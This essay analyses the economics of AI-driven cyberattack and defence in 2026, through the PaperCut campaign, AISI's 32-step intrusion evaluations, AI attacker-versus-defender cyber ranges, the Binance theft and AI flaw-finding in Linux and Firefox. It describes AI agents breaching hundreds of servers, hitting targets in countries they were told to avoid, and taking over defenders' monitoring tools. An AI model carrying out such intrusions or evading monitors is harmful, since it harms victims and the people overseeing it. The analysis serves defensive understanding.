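The example is harsher than reality in one way, because it covers only one contest, and a flaw that everyone has patched stays closed in later ones. Fixing flaws may also take less work in future. Google now supplies AI-written, automatically verified patches for some of the flaws its free testing service finds in open-source code. At curl, a few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but most fixes still took human work.

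Maintainers will soon have less time to patch flaws. Starting with flaws it reports in January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them and may grant an extra 14 days. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find the same flaw before users know about it, but publishing a flaw before the patch is ready shows attackers where to look.

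## The PaperCut attacks: cheap probing in attackers' hands

PaperCut makes software that manages printers in schools, libraries and offices. On August 27, 2026, it warned of two serious flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later, an attacker set AI agents to work on those flaws, and within about two days the agents had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to study attacks, reconstructed the campaign and thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian.

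| Time since the attacker started | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of that target's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Mass campaign begins, with 11 organizations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 32 hours 27 minutes | More than 223 servers breached |
| 49 hours | At least 440 servers breached |

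The attacker didn't need to find a new flaw, because PaperCut had already published a warning and released a fixed version. Hundreds of agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's programming tool Codex. They used familiar techniques to write and test an exploit, list possible victims and carry out the break-ins. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the working files, which the attacker had left open on the internet, and concludes that AI mattered mainly because it saved human labor.

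The agents also used their failures to improve later attempts. One file sorts 291 failed attempts by cause so that the next round could deal with each problem. Between the night of September 1 and the following afternoon, retries and newly added targets nearly doubled the number of breached servers. When a server is vulnerable and an attempt fails only because the attack was faulty, later attempts can be more likely to succeed than the first, whereas the breach formula gives every attempt the same chance.

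The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 breached servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. Those takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes each, not counting several days in which the attacker did nothing with some of its victims, so it could probably have taken over more networks. In at least one case, though, a protective filter in front of the server blocked the attack.

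British banks could watch where card thieves struck and then protect that point. PaperCut's customers had little chance to do the same, because most had only one server and less than 14 hours passed between the first break-in and the mass campaign. PaperCut's own warning, four days earlier, was more useful.

### When a probe pays

Suppose a probe costs c, succeeds with probability q and brings the attacker a prize V if it succeeds. It pays on average when

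q × V > c

The table shows how likely success must be before a probe breaks even. The costs are illustrative.

| Prize | Chance needed at $1,000 per probe | Chance needed at $1 per probe |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Never pays | 1 in 500 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 million |

If a dental practice would pay a $5,000 ransom, an attacker with a 1% chance of getting in can expect to make $50 per probe, before costs. The practice is too small to be worth attacking when a probe costs $1,000, but not when it costs $1. Cheaper probes also make it practical to try unlikely flaws. An attacker with $1,000 could once make only one probe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but can now make a thousand. If the probes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

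Breaking in is only part of the work, however. A thief still has to sell the data or collect a ransom, move the money and avoid arrest. If these steps cost h for each successful break-in, a probe pays only when

q × (V − h) > c

With h at $4,000 and a 1% chance of success, cutting the cost of a probe from $1,000 to $1 lowers the smallest prize worth pursuing from $104,000 to $4,100. Probing becomes a thousand times cheaper, but the smallest worthwhile prize shrinks only by a factor of 25. A $500 prize isn't worth pursuing even if the probe is free, because h alone is more than $500.

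The PaperCut attacker seems to have run into some of these limits. GreyNoise could not tell whether the plan was to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to others, and the attacker left many of the breached servers alone at first. If a person must negotiate with each victim, a gang that can handle ten victims a month gains little from having 440. Selling access to other gangs would get around that limit, and AI may eventually do more of the negotiating.

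The attacker also had trouble controlling which victims the agents chose. It told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and several of its neighbors, perhaps to stay out of trouble with the police there. But GreyNoise's list of victims includes 20 servers in eight of those countries. An attacker who can't fully control its agents runs a risk that grows with the number of break-ins. Leaving the files open was another mistake, because they helped investigators trace what the agents had done.

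Preparing an attack on a program costs the same however many victims there are. If it costs $10,000 and each copy of the program yields $100 on average, the attacker needs more than 100 copies to make a profit. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from the university security center UT Austin RSOC, describes a log in which an AI agent reasoned this way. The agent gave up on a program with only 84 running copies, probably none of them exploitable, and looked for more widely used software. Rare software therefore gives some protection against attackers who want many victims. That protection shrinks as preparation gets cheaper. At $500 per program, six copies would be enough to make a profit.

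### A race between attackers and patches

The break-even rule treats each probe separately, but a flaw that one attacker exploits can attract others. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this effect. In its model, new flaws appear at random, and the defender discovers each one after a random delay and puts it in a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers find the same flaws and attract more attackers.

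The line is easiest to follow with numbers. In the model, the average time from discovery to patch is

1 / (fixes per week − arrivals per week)

A team that can fix 10 flaws a week and receives 8 has an average delay of half a week. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 9.5 a week, the team's spare capacity falls from 2 fixes a week to 0.5, and the average delay quadruples to two weeks. Flaws arrive irregularly and some take longer to fix than others, so a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to recover from a bad week. At 10 or more arrivals a week, the backlog grows without limit.

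Each active attacker attracts new ones at a constant rate, uses the flaw once, and then leaves. The attackers' net growth is the rate at which they attract others minus the rate at which they leave. Cosandal and colleagues calculate how many times, on average, attackers use a flaw before a patch removes it. They count attacks, not damage, so a stolen hospital database counts the same as a harmless intrusion.

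In the main version of the model, this average is finite only if attackers' net growth is slower than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity. Suppose the attackers on a flaw grow at a rate of 1 per week, which multiplies their number by about 20 in three weeks and by 400 in six. With a spare capacity of 2, only one flaw in 400 is still waiting for a patch after three weeks, and one in 160,000 after six, so old flaws disappear faster than the attackers multiply. With a spare capacity of 0.5, 22% are still waiting after three weeks and 5% after six. The attackers now multiply faster than the old flaws disappear, so the oldest flaws account for more and more of the attacks and the average is infinite. Each flaw still receives a finite number of attacks, but a few wait so long for a patch that they dominate the average.

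Cosandal and colleagues then ask what happens if AI makes both sides twice as fast. Equal cuts in costs cancel out in Clark and Konrad's contest, but this equal speed-up hurts the defender. The average number of attacks per flaw is 34 before the speed-up and has no finite value after it. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper. The other two are calculated from its formula with one or two assumptions changed.

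| Rate | Before | Both sides twice as fast | Attackers also leave twice as fast | New flaws also appear twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' net growth | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Average attacks per flaw | 34 | No finite average | 6.6 | 34 |

The result depends on the researchers' choice to hold fixed the rate at which attackers leave. In the example, attackers attract others at a rate of 0.40 and leave at a rate of 0.25, for a net growth of 0.15. AI doubles the first rate to 0.80, which raises net growth to 0.55, almost four times as much. The discovery rate only doubles, so growth in attackers outpaces it. If attackers also finished and left twice as fast, the same AI would cut the average from 34 attacks to fewer than seven.

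That improvement also assumes that new flaws keep appearing at the same rate. Because patching speeds up while that rate stays fixed, the defender's spare capacity grows sixfold. If programmers who use AI also produce flaws twice as fast, every rate in the model doubles and the average returns to 34.

Even under the paper's assumptions, a smaller speed-up can help the defender. If both sides become 30% faster, the average number of attacks falls to about 19. At 50% it returns to 34, and from 67% upward it has no limit.

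In this version, the attackers' growth also never slows, however many victims they have robbed. In a second version, in which interest in a flaw fades over time, the average stays finite. PaperCut is closer to the second version, because a campaign that has breached most of the vulnerable servers has few left to attack. The exact tipping point is therefore less useful than the shape of the delay formula, which holds in both versions and gives long delays for any team that runs close to capacity.

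### Have more known flaws meant more attacks?

Exploited flaws have increased more slowly than published ones, according to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos. By the end of September, the number of published flaws was up 105% on the year before, while the US government's catalog of exploited flaws was up only 37%, after growing by 30% the previous year. The gap is even clearer in Microsoft's September release. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in it when Dontje (2026) wrote *There's only so much code*.

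VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers exploited for the first time in the first half of the year. That was 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers exploited flaws that researchers had found with AI tools at a similar rate, 14 out of 1,061, or about 1.3%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 exploited flaws for all of 2025, so the pace in early 2026 was about 12% higher.

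Google's security researchers found a steeper rise. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), they recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate 67% higher. The three counts use different definitions and periods, but all of them went up. Exploitation has still grown more slowly than discovery.

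Most of the growth in Google's count came from flaws that were already public, as in the PaperCut campaign. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and published warnings into exploits more quickly. Attacks on flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about rose less, from eight a month to 11, although Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports a jump to 22 in August. One month is too little to show a trend, but a sustained rise could mean that attackers have started to find flaws for themselves as cheaply as defenders do.

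The figures for time to exploitation look contradictory at first:

- Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80.
- The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days for serious flaws in the third quarter, with 71% of exploitation in the first week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).
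- Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found an average below zero, according to GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero*, which means that attacks typically came before the public warning.

They can all be right, because Rapid7 tracked only 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, while a broader list will include older and less attractive ones that attackers took months to exploit. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can also pull an average below zero without moving the median much. In VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Together with the shorter median, this suggests that attackers have become faster mainly at using flaws that someone else has published.

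None of these counts measures the number of victims per flaw. The PaperCut attacker used two flaws against 440 servers, but would add only two entries to any list of flaws. Rapid7's ransomware figures come closer to counting victims. Gangs listed 881 American victims on their websites in the second quarter and 1,112 in the third, a 26% increase, but gangs choose whom to list and the numbers vary from quarter to quarter.

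It is also hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused. Christiaan Beek, who heads threat research at Rapid7, told Help Net Security that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports the company tracked in its third quarter described AI as a working part of an attack. The true share could be higher, because victims usually see the break-in but not the tools behind it. Without the files that the attacker left open, investigators might have taken the PaperCut campaign for ordinary automation.

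Software flaws are also only one way in. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches attributes 20% of them to exploited flaws, 22% to stolen or misused login details and 16% to deceptive emails. In Mandiant's 2025 report, which covers the firm's own investigations, the shares are 33%, 16% and 14%. Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026) reports that tricks that get people to run harmful commands themselves made up 31.8% of Rapid7's cases in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker will not pay even $1 to probe for a flaw if a stolen password costs less and works more often. This limits the number of break-ins that cheaper probing can add, though one kind of break-in can lead to another. The login details from 280 PaperCut servers could well turn up later in attacks that investigators attribute to stolen passwords.

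### What it takes to finish a repair

The Verizon and Mandiant shares appear in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a May paper on the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. The Glasswing figures fit its argument that once searching for flaws is cheap, a defender is limited by how many it can check, patch and release fixes for in a given time.

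The paper adds up the costs along the way and divides them by the number of real flaws:

cost per accepted fix = (search + checking + preparing the fix + review and release) / real flaws

Suppose an AI system produces 100 suspected flaws for $1,000. People paid $100 an hour spend two hours checking each one, which costs $20,000, and find that 50 are real. Preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix takes eight hours per real flaw, which adds $40,000. The total is $61,000, or $1,220 per fix. Making the search free would lower that only to $1,200, while using AI to halve the human work would lower it to $620.

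Attackers also have to spend money on turning a suspected flaw into a reliable attack, which Pesoli and colleagues point out is much harder on a well-defended device. In 2024, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working iPhone exploit. The earlier calculation included only the attacker's search costs, so it is too pessimistic for targets like the iPhone. It fits PaperCut better, where the agents went from a public warning to a working break-in within an afternoon. The iPhone offer also predates the ability of models like Mythos to write exploits, so it may no longer be a good guide to the cost.

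The paper is about how many repairs a defender can complete, but an attack like the one on PaperCut suggests that the time each repair takes matters more. The queue model connects the two. For the team with 9.5 arrivals a week, raising capacity from 10 fixes a week to 11 cuts the average delay from two weeks to less than five days. A small increase in capacity shortens delays most for teams that are nearly overwhelmed, as many open-source maintainers are.

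PaperCut had released its patch before the attacks began, however, so more capacity at the company would not have protected customers who had yet to install it. Cisco Talos (2026) says large organizations typically take 30 to 90 days to install patches. If customers installed PaperCut's patch at an even pace over 30 days, only 13% would have had it after four days. A third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's count for 2026 were from 2025 or earlier, so attackers could often rely on targets not having installed available patches. Verizon's 2026 report also finds a widening gap between the publication of flaws and their repair, according to Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed data to the report.

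Defenders can choose which flaws to fix first, although the queue model assumes they fix them in order. Attackers use so few flaws that a defender who could predict them would need very little capacity to stay ahead. Cisco Talos tried to predict them with a public scoring system that estimates each flaw's chance of exploitation. Of about 3,700 flaws in the top severity range in the first half of 2026, 95% had an estimated chance below 5%. Only 32 had an estimated chance of at least 50%, and 25 of those were already in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws.

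A defender who relies on the catalog alone can still be too late. In November, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks on VulnCheck's decoy systems came within a day, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. The attackers used only eight flaws, though more than 100 were published for OpenEMR that month. By December 4, none of the eight was in the government's catalog.

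## A 32-step simulated intrusion: when the attacker must get every step right

The PaperCut attacker took full control of the network at only a few of the organizations it broke into. After breaking in, an intruder usually has to learn what is on the network, collect passwords, and move from machine to machine until it reaches the one that holds the money or data. One open entry point is enough to get in, but every later step can fail or set off an alarm.

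The security writer Richard Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma in a 2009 TaoSecurity post, and ExtraHop, a company that sells detection tools, credits him with coining the phrase. He had made a similar argument in 2006, and the reasoning is probably older, since researchers were already building systems to detect intruders in the 1980s. Bejtlich accepted that on most networks one foothold soon leads to the rest. But he argued that a bigger break-in is more likely to attract attention, because each machine an intruder takes over leaves more signs. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* goes further and claims that people who say attackers need to succeed only once have often never investigated an attack.

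### The odds of staying unseen

If each of n steps has an independent chance d of raising an alarm, the intruder completes them all unseen with probability

(1 − d)^n

The same formula gives the chance that all of a defender's entry points hold, but here the intruder is the one who must succeed every time. If each of the 32 steps carries a 2% chance of detection, the intruder completes them all unseen 52% of the time. At 10% per step, that falls to 3%. Alarms that usually miss the intruder can therefore still protect a network well if they cover many steps.

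If an intruder needs three tries at every step, and each try has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of staying unseen falls from 52% to 14%. Shortcuts help the intruder because there are fewer steps at which to be detected. With only eight steps and a 10% chance of detection at each, the intruder stays unseen 43% of the time.

The alarms must also be independent. Suppose half of all intruders use a method that none of the alarms recognizes. Even if each step has a 10% chance of exposing an intruder from the other half, 52% of all intruders get through undetected, the same share as if each step had a 2% chance of exposing any intruder. The formula also assumes that someone acts on the alarm before the intruder finishes.

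### Thirty-two steps with nobody watching

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack, called The Last Ones, to test whether AI models can carry out a whole intrusion. The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to gain full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

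AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Models got further the more tokens they used, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would improve beyond the 100 million limit. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

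*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August, the best score was 7 successes in 10 attempts, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to let anyone download, succeeded once in 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably score higher.

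In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole chain. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the chain in one attempt out of ten would succeed at each step 93% of the time. To complete it in seven attempts out of ten, the model would need to succeed at each step 98.9% of the time.

The simulation leaves out detection, which Bejtlich's argument depends on. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model can retry a step until its tokens run out. The designers also made sure that a path to full control exists. Suppose the best model's 70% success rate carried over to a network where any alarm ended the attempt. About 2% of attempts would succeed if each step had a 10% chance of detection, and about 37% would succeed if that chance were 2%.

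AISI said in April that it would build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response. It had not posted results from any such test on its blog by late October.

### Tests with a defender present

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They hid files on simulated networks and gave the attacker an hour to collect them. The table shows their results with Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides. The cost is the approximate list price of the defender's model use and excludes human work.

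| Network | Defense | Files lost | Cost of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 | None |
| 6 machines | One machine guarded | 4 of 6 | $10.39 |
| 6 machines | A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 |
| 6 machines | One agent managing every machine | 0 of 6 | $2.81 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 | None |
| 30 machines | One machine guarded | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
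| 30 machines | A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| 30 machines | One agent managing every machine | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Guarding one machine helped little because the attacker could use an identical one nearby. Guarding every machine worked, but mostly because the defenders closed the entry points before the attacker got through them. That supports the weakest-link rule more than the idea that defenders can wait for a single alarm. On the larger network, the defenders also made every server unreachable, presumably for legitimate users too.

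Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 longer sessions, each with a 30-minute head start for the defender. In all ten sessions on a simulated company network, the attacker won, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. In all ten on a network shared by a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender held out or the session ended in a stalemate. (In one of these, the attacker took two machines after the defender had stopped early.)

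Whether and how quickly defenders noticed the attacker explains little of this difference. They took between 8 minutes and more than 2 hours, and in three sessions they never noticed. One defender on the company network spotted the break-in within 21 minutes but still lost four machines, and it caused five incidents by making security changes that went too far. On the other network, one defender missed an attacker that guessed passwords more than 80,000 times, but the barriers between parts of the network held.

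Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout alone decided the outcome. Two networks are too few to establish that, because they differed in other ways. The company network also had several sections, but preset and reused passwords let attackers move between them. The attackers made little effort to hide, so a careful intruder might be harder to detect than these results suggest. Both papers come largely from Alias Robotics, a company that develops security AI and supplied one of the defending models.

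### How fast the alarm has to work

In a follow-up post, TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich acknowledged that intruders who stay briefly and take little are harder to detect, but argued that this helps the defense because it limits what they can do. An AI intruder, however, can do a lot in a short stay. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, one attacker controlled the whole company network after 84 minutes without the defender noticing, and some of the PaperCut takeovers were faster.

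The attacker's speed affects how many alarms are early enough for the defender to act on. Suppose an intrusion has 32 equally long steps, each with a 10% chance of raising an alarm. The defender needs some time after an alarm to shut the intruder out, so an alarm near the end comes too late. An expert who takes 20 hours spends 37.5 minutes on each step, so a defender who responds within an hour can still stop the intrusion after an alarm at any of the first 30 steps.

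| Time the intruder needs for all 32 steps | Chance of success if the response takes an hour | Chance of success if the response takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4% | 4% |
| 2 hours | 19% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 5% |

If defenders take an hour to respond, an intruder who works ten times as fast as the expert succeeds more than four times as often, and one who works twenty times as fast always succeeds. Responding within five minutes removes almost all of that advantage. In practice, a response that fast would have to be automatic, so the software would cut off a machine before anyone checked whether the alarm was false.

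Barriers inside the network can also give defenders more time. With no defender present, an AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the simulated company network and about 48 hours of work to take over the better-separated one. Several layers of defense therefore help even if each layer eventually fails, as long as someone is watching while the attacker works through them.

### The Binance theft

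Time helps defenders only if they use it well. On October 29, 2026, thieves who had been preparing since June took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The table is based on Binance's initial report, as described by The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. Binance has promised that outside security firms will review its findings.

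| Date | What the attackers did | Binance's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer through a tampered download | Found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the passwords |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview | None; its security software missed the malware |
| October 20 | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers | None reported |
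| October 29 | Used stolen login details to run a program that emptied wallets | Noticed after the transfers had begun |

Binance detected the first step more than three months before the theft and removed the attackers from the engineer's computer. This ended the first break-in, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets. In October, they took over the same engineer's computer again.

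Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If every attempt had 32 steps and a 10% chance of detection at each, a single attempt would have only a 3% chance of going unseen, but the chance that at least one of the 57 went unseen would be 86%. The attempts were probably not independent, and many may have been much simpler, but the calculation shows the limit of the intruder's dilemma. It can make any one attempt likely to fail, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A criminal who risks arrest after a failed attempt may stop, while a group that works for a government can often start again.

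The internal AI tool was the only new element of the attack, according to Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore. He thinks the rest, including the fake recruiter, the infected software and the reused login details, needed no language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, which cites an article in The Jerusalem Post. The day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) found no evidence that the attackers had used AI of their own. The case is therefore better evidence of the risk of giving an internal tool wide access than of the speed of AI intruders. A fake interview also depends on someone looking for a job, and faster software does little to change that.

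The last layer of protection also failed. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi told The National that the secret keys to the wallets had not leaked. The attackers didn't need them, because they controlled software that had permission to approve withdrawals. Keeping the keys secret therefore added no separate layer of protection against an intruder who could make Binance's own systems use them.

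Once the theft began, the attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) reports that the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first, despite Binance's efforts to halt withdrawals. The late response still helped because some of the stolen money could be frozen, which is not possible with a stolen copy of a dental practice's patient records. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) puts the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. Tether and Circle, which issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, were among the companies that helped freeze it, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

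### What it costs to watch everything

Checking an alarm costs much more than producing one. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, its security software examines 1,000 events a day on each, and it raises a false alarm for one event in 10,000. That makes 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 25 hours of work a day, which at $100 an hour costs about $900,000 a year.

A 32-step intrusion with a 10% chance of an alarm at each step adds about three real alarms to the false ones. If the staff have time to check only half of all alarms, the chance of detection at each step drops to 5%, and the intruder's chance of completing all 32 steps undetected rises from 3% to 19%.

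The cost of false alarms grows more slowly with network size than the cost of closing every entry point. Ten times as many computers produce ten times as many false alarms, but the same alarm rate still catches a 32-step intrusion 97% of the time. The dental practices had to spend about 14 times as much to keep the risk of a breach at 5% when the number of entry points grew tenfold. Detection can therefore slow the rise in defense spending, as long as an intruder still needs many steps on the larger network.

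AI could make the checking cheaper. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one agent managing 30 machines cost $1.31 for an hour, or about $11,500 over a year at that rate. Thirty separate agents cost $63 for an hour, or about $550,000 over a year. The yearly estimates are rough, because the agents did much of their work at the start of the session, and quiet hours might cost less.

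Acting on every alarm also does harm. A defender that shuts down a server at every suspicion may do more damage in a year than the intruders it stops. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested three automated defenders on a simulated network, in some runs with simulated employees at work. The defender with the best overall score intervened less than the other two, and it won largely because the penalty for its interventions was smaller.

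Some useful warnings come from employees, who may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal notes that someone who downloads malware during a job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job on a work computer. Segal advises companies to promise in advance not to punish people who report such incidents. Such a promise costs almost nothing, and an early report could have given Binance several weeks to act before the theft.

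Watching everything from one place also creates a new entry point. The single agent that protected 30 machines cheaply had full access to all of them. In 8 of the 10 sessions on the company network, the attackers in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues took over the defender's own security tool and used it to control other machines. An intruder who disables the alarms this way no longer has to avoid detection at all 32 steps. If each step carries a 10% chance of detection, disabling the alarms after the eighth step raises the chance of staying unseen from 3% to 43%.

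## Linux and Firefox: whether the supply of flaws can run out

A company has to watch its network for as long as it has something worth stealing, but the work of fixing flaws could end, because a flaw that everyone has patched is gone for good. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers might eventually have none left to use. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of the web browser Firefox, expects roughly that. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes him as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

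In the 2000s, before AI could search code, security researchers disagreed about whether the supply of flaws in a program could run out. Some thought that large programs held so many flaws that fixing a few hundred made no difference to attackers, as in Anderson's imaginary program with a million bugs. Others pointed to old, stable code in which discoveries had become rarer. Searching was too slow to settle the question, but AI has since searched Linux and Firefox far more thoroughly.

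### Linux in 2026

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. It has more than 40 million lines of code. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, publishes a test version almost every week and comments on it in a public message.

When Linux 7.0 came out in April, Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.0*, guessed that AI tools would keep finding "corner cases" and that a steady stream of small fixes might be the "new normal" for a while. By May, the main problem was duplicates, because people ran the same tools on the same code and sent the same findings to a private security list, which Torvalds called almost unmanageable. Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the flaw weeks ago. LinuxBot, in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, quotes Torvalds as concluding that flaws found with AI are hardly ever secret and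 that handling them in private wastes everyone's time.

Duplicate reports can help estimate how many flaws are left. If two people search independently, find 100 flaws each and have 50 in common, each has probably found about half of them, so the total is around 200. But two people with the same tool will find the same easy flaws however many hard ones remain. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs are duplicates, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. Since many of those searches were not independent, the kernel could still hold far more flaws than an estimate based on that figure.

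Linux kernel updates kept growing. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports that in August, Torvalds called one test version the biggest of its kind in years. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of published flaws per kernel version rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 in version 7.2. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* puts the new figure at more than 1,500. Version 7.4 opened in November with a record 19,671 changes, 21% more than the version before.

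On November 8, Torvalds relayed better news about BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small user-supplied programs once they pass the verifier's safety checks. Its maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, said that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Linuxiac quotes Torvalds as saying that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point, but the tide might be starting to turn. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) describes the BPF fixes as written by AI, but in the other two accounts Starovoitov's claim is about fixes in general.

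Linux Stans suggests that BPF might be ahead because AI tools have reviewed its patches for some time and can catch flaws before the code enters the kernel. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also come with a test that shows if the flaw returns. But the claim comes from one maintainer and includes no counts, and reports can also fall because people stop sending them. The claim also covers only reported flaws. Less than four weeks later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported a newly found flaw in the BPF verifier.

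Many more reports are on the way. In mid-October, OpenAI had AI agents search the 7% of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matters most for security. Within 12 hours they listed 2,308 possible flaws, and other agents then reproduced 1,724 of them. For 948, the agents built exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of $1,279 each, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). When the project ended after ten days, 61 of the 948 had a patch in the kernel, 43 had one in preparation, 299 were under public discussion, and at least 545 had not reached any of these stages. OpenAI is reporting its findings in phases, so a subsystem that has caught up on its reports could fall behind again.

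### Firefox after the big clean-up

In February, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* (2026). Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity. Its recent fixes also included a 20-year-old flaw.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April and says that more than 100 people contributed code. It also says that Mozilla had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws.

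The later versions support that. In July, Mozilla patched two critical flaws whose exploit code was already public, though it knew of no attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws. The Turkish-language article Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) warns against comparing this number with earlier ones, because Mozilla used to publish many flaws under one CVE number and now lists them separately. But the April figure already counts individual flaws, so a rough comparison is possible.

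| Period | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 | 5–7 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 99 |
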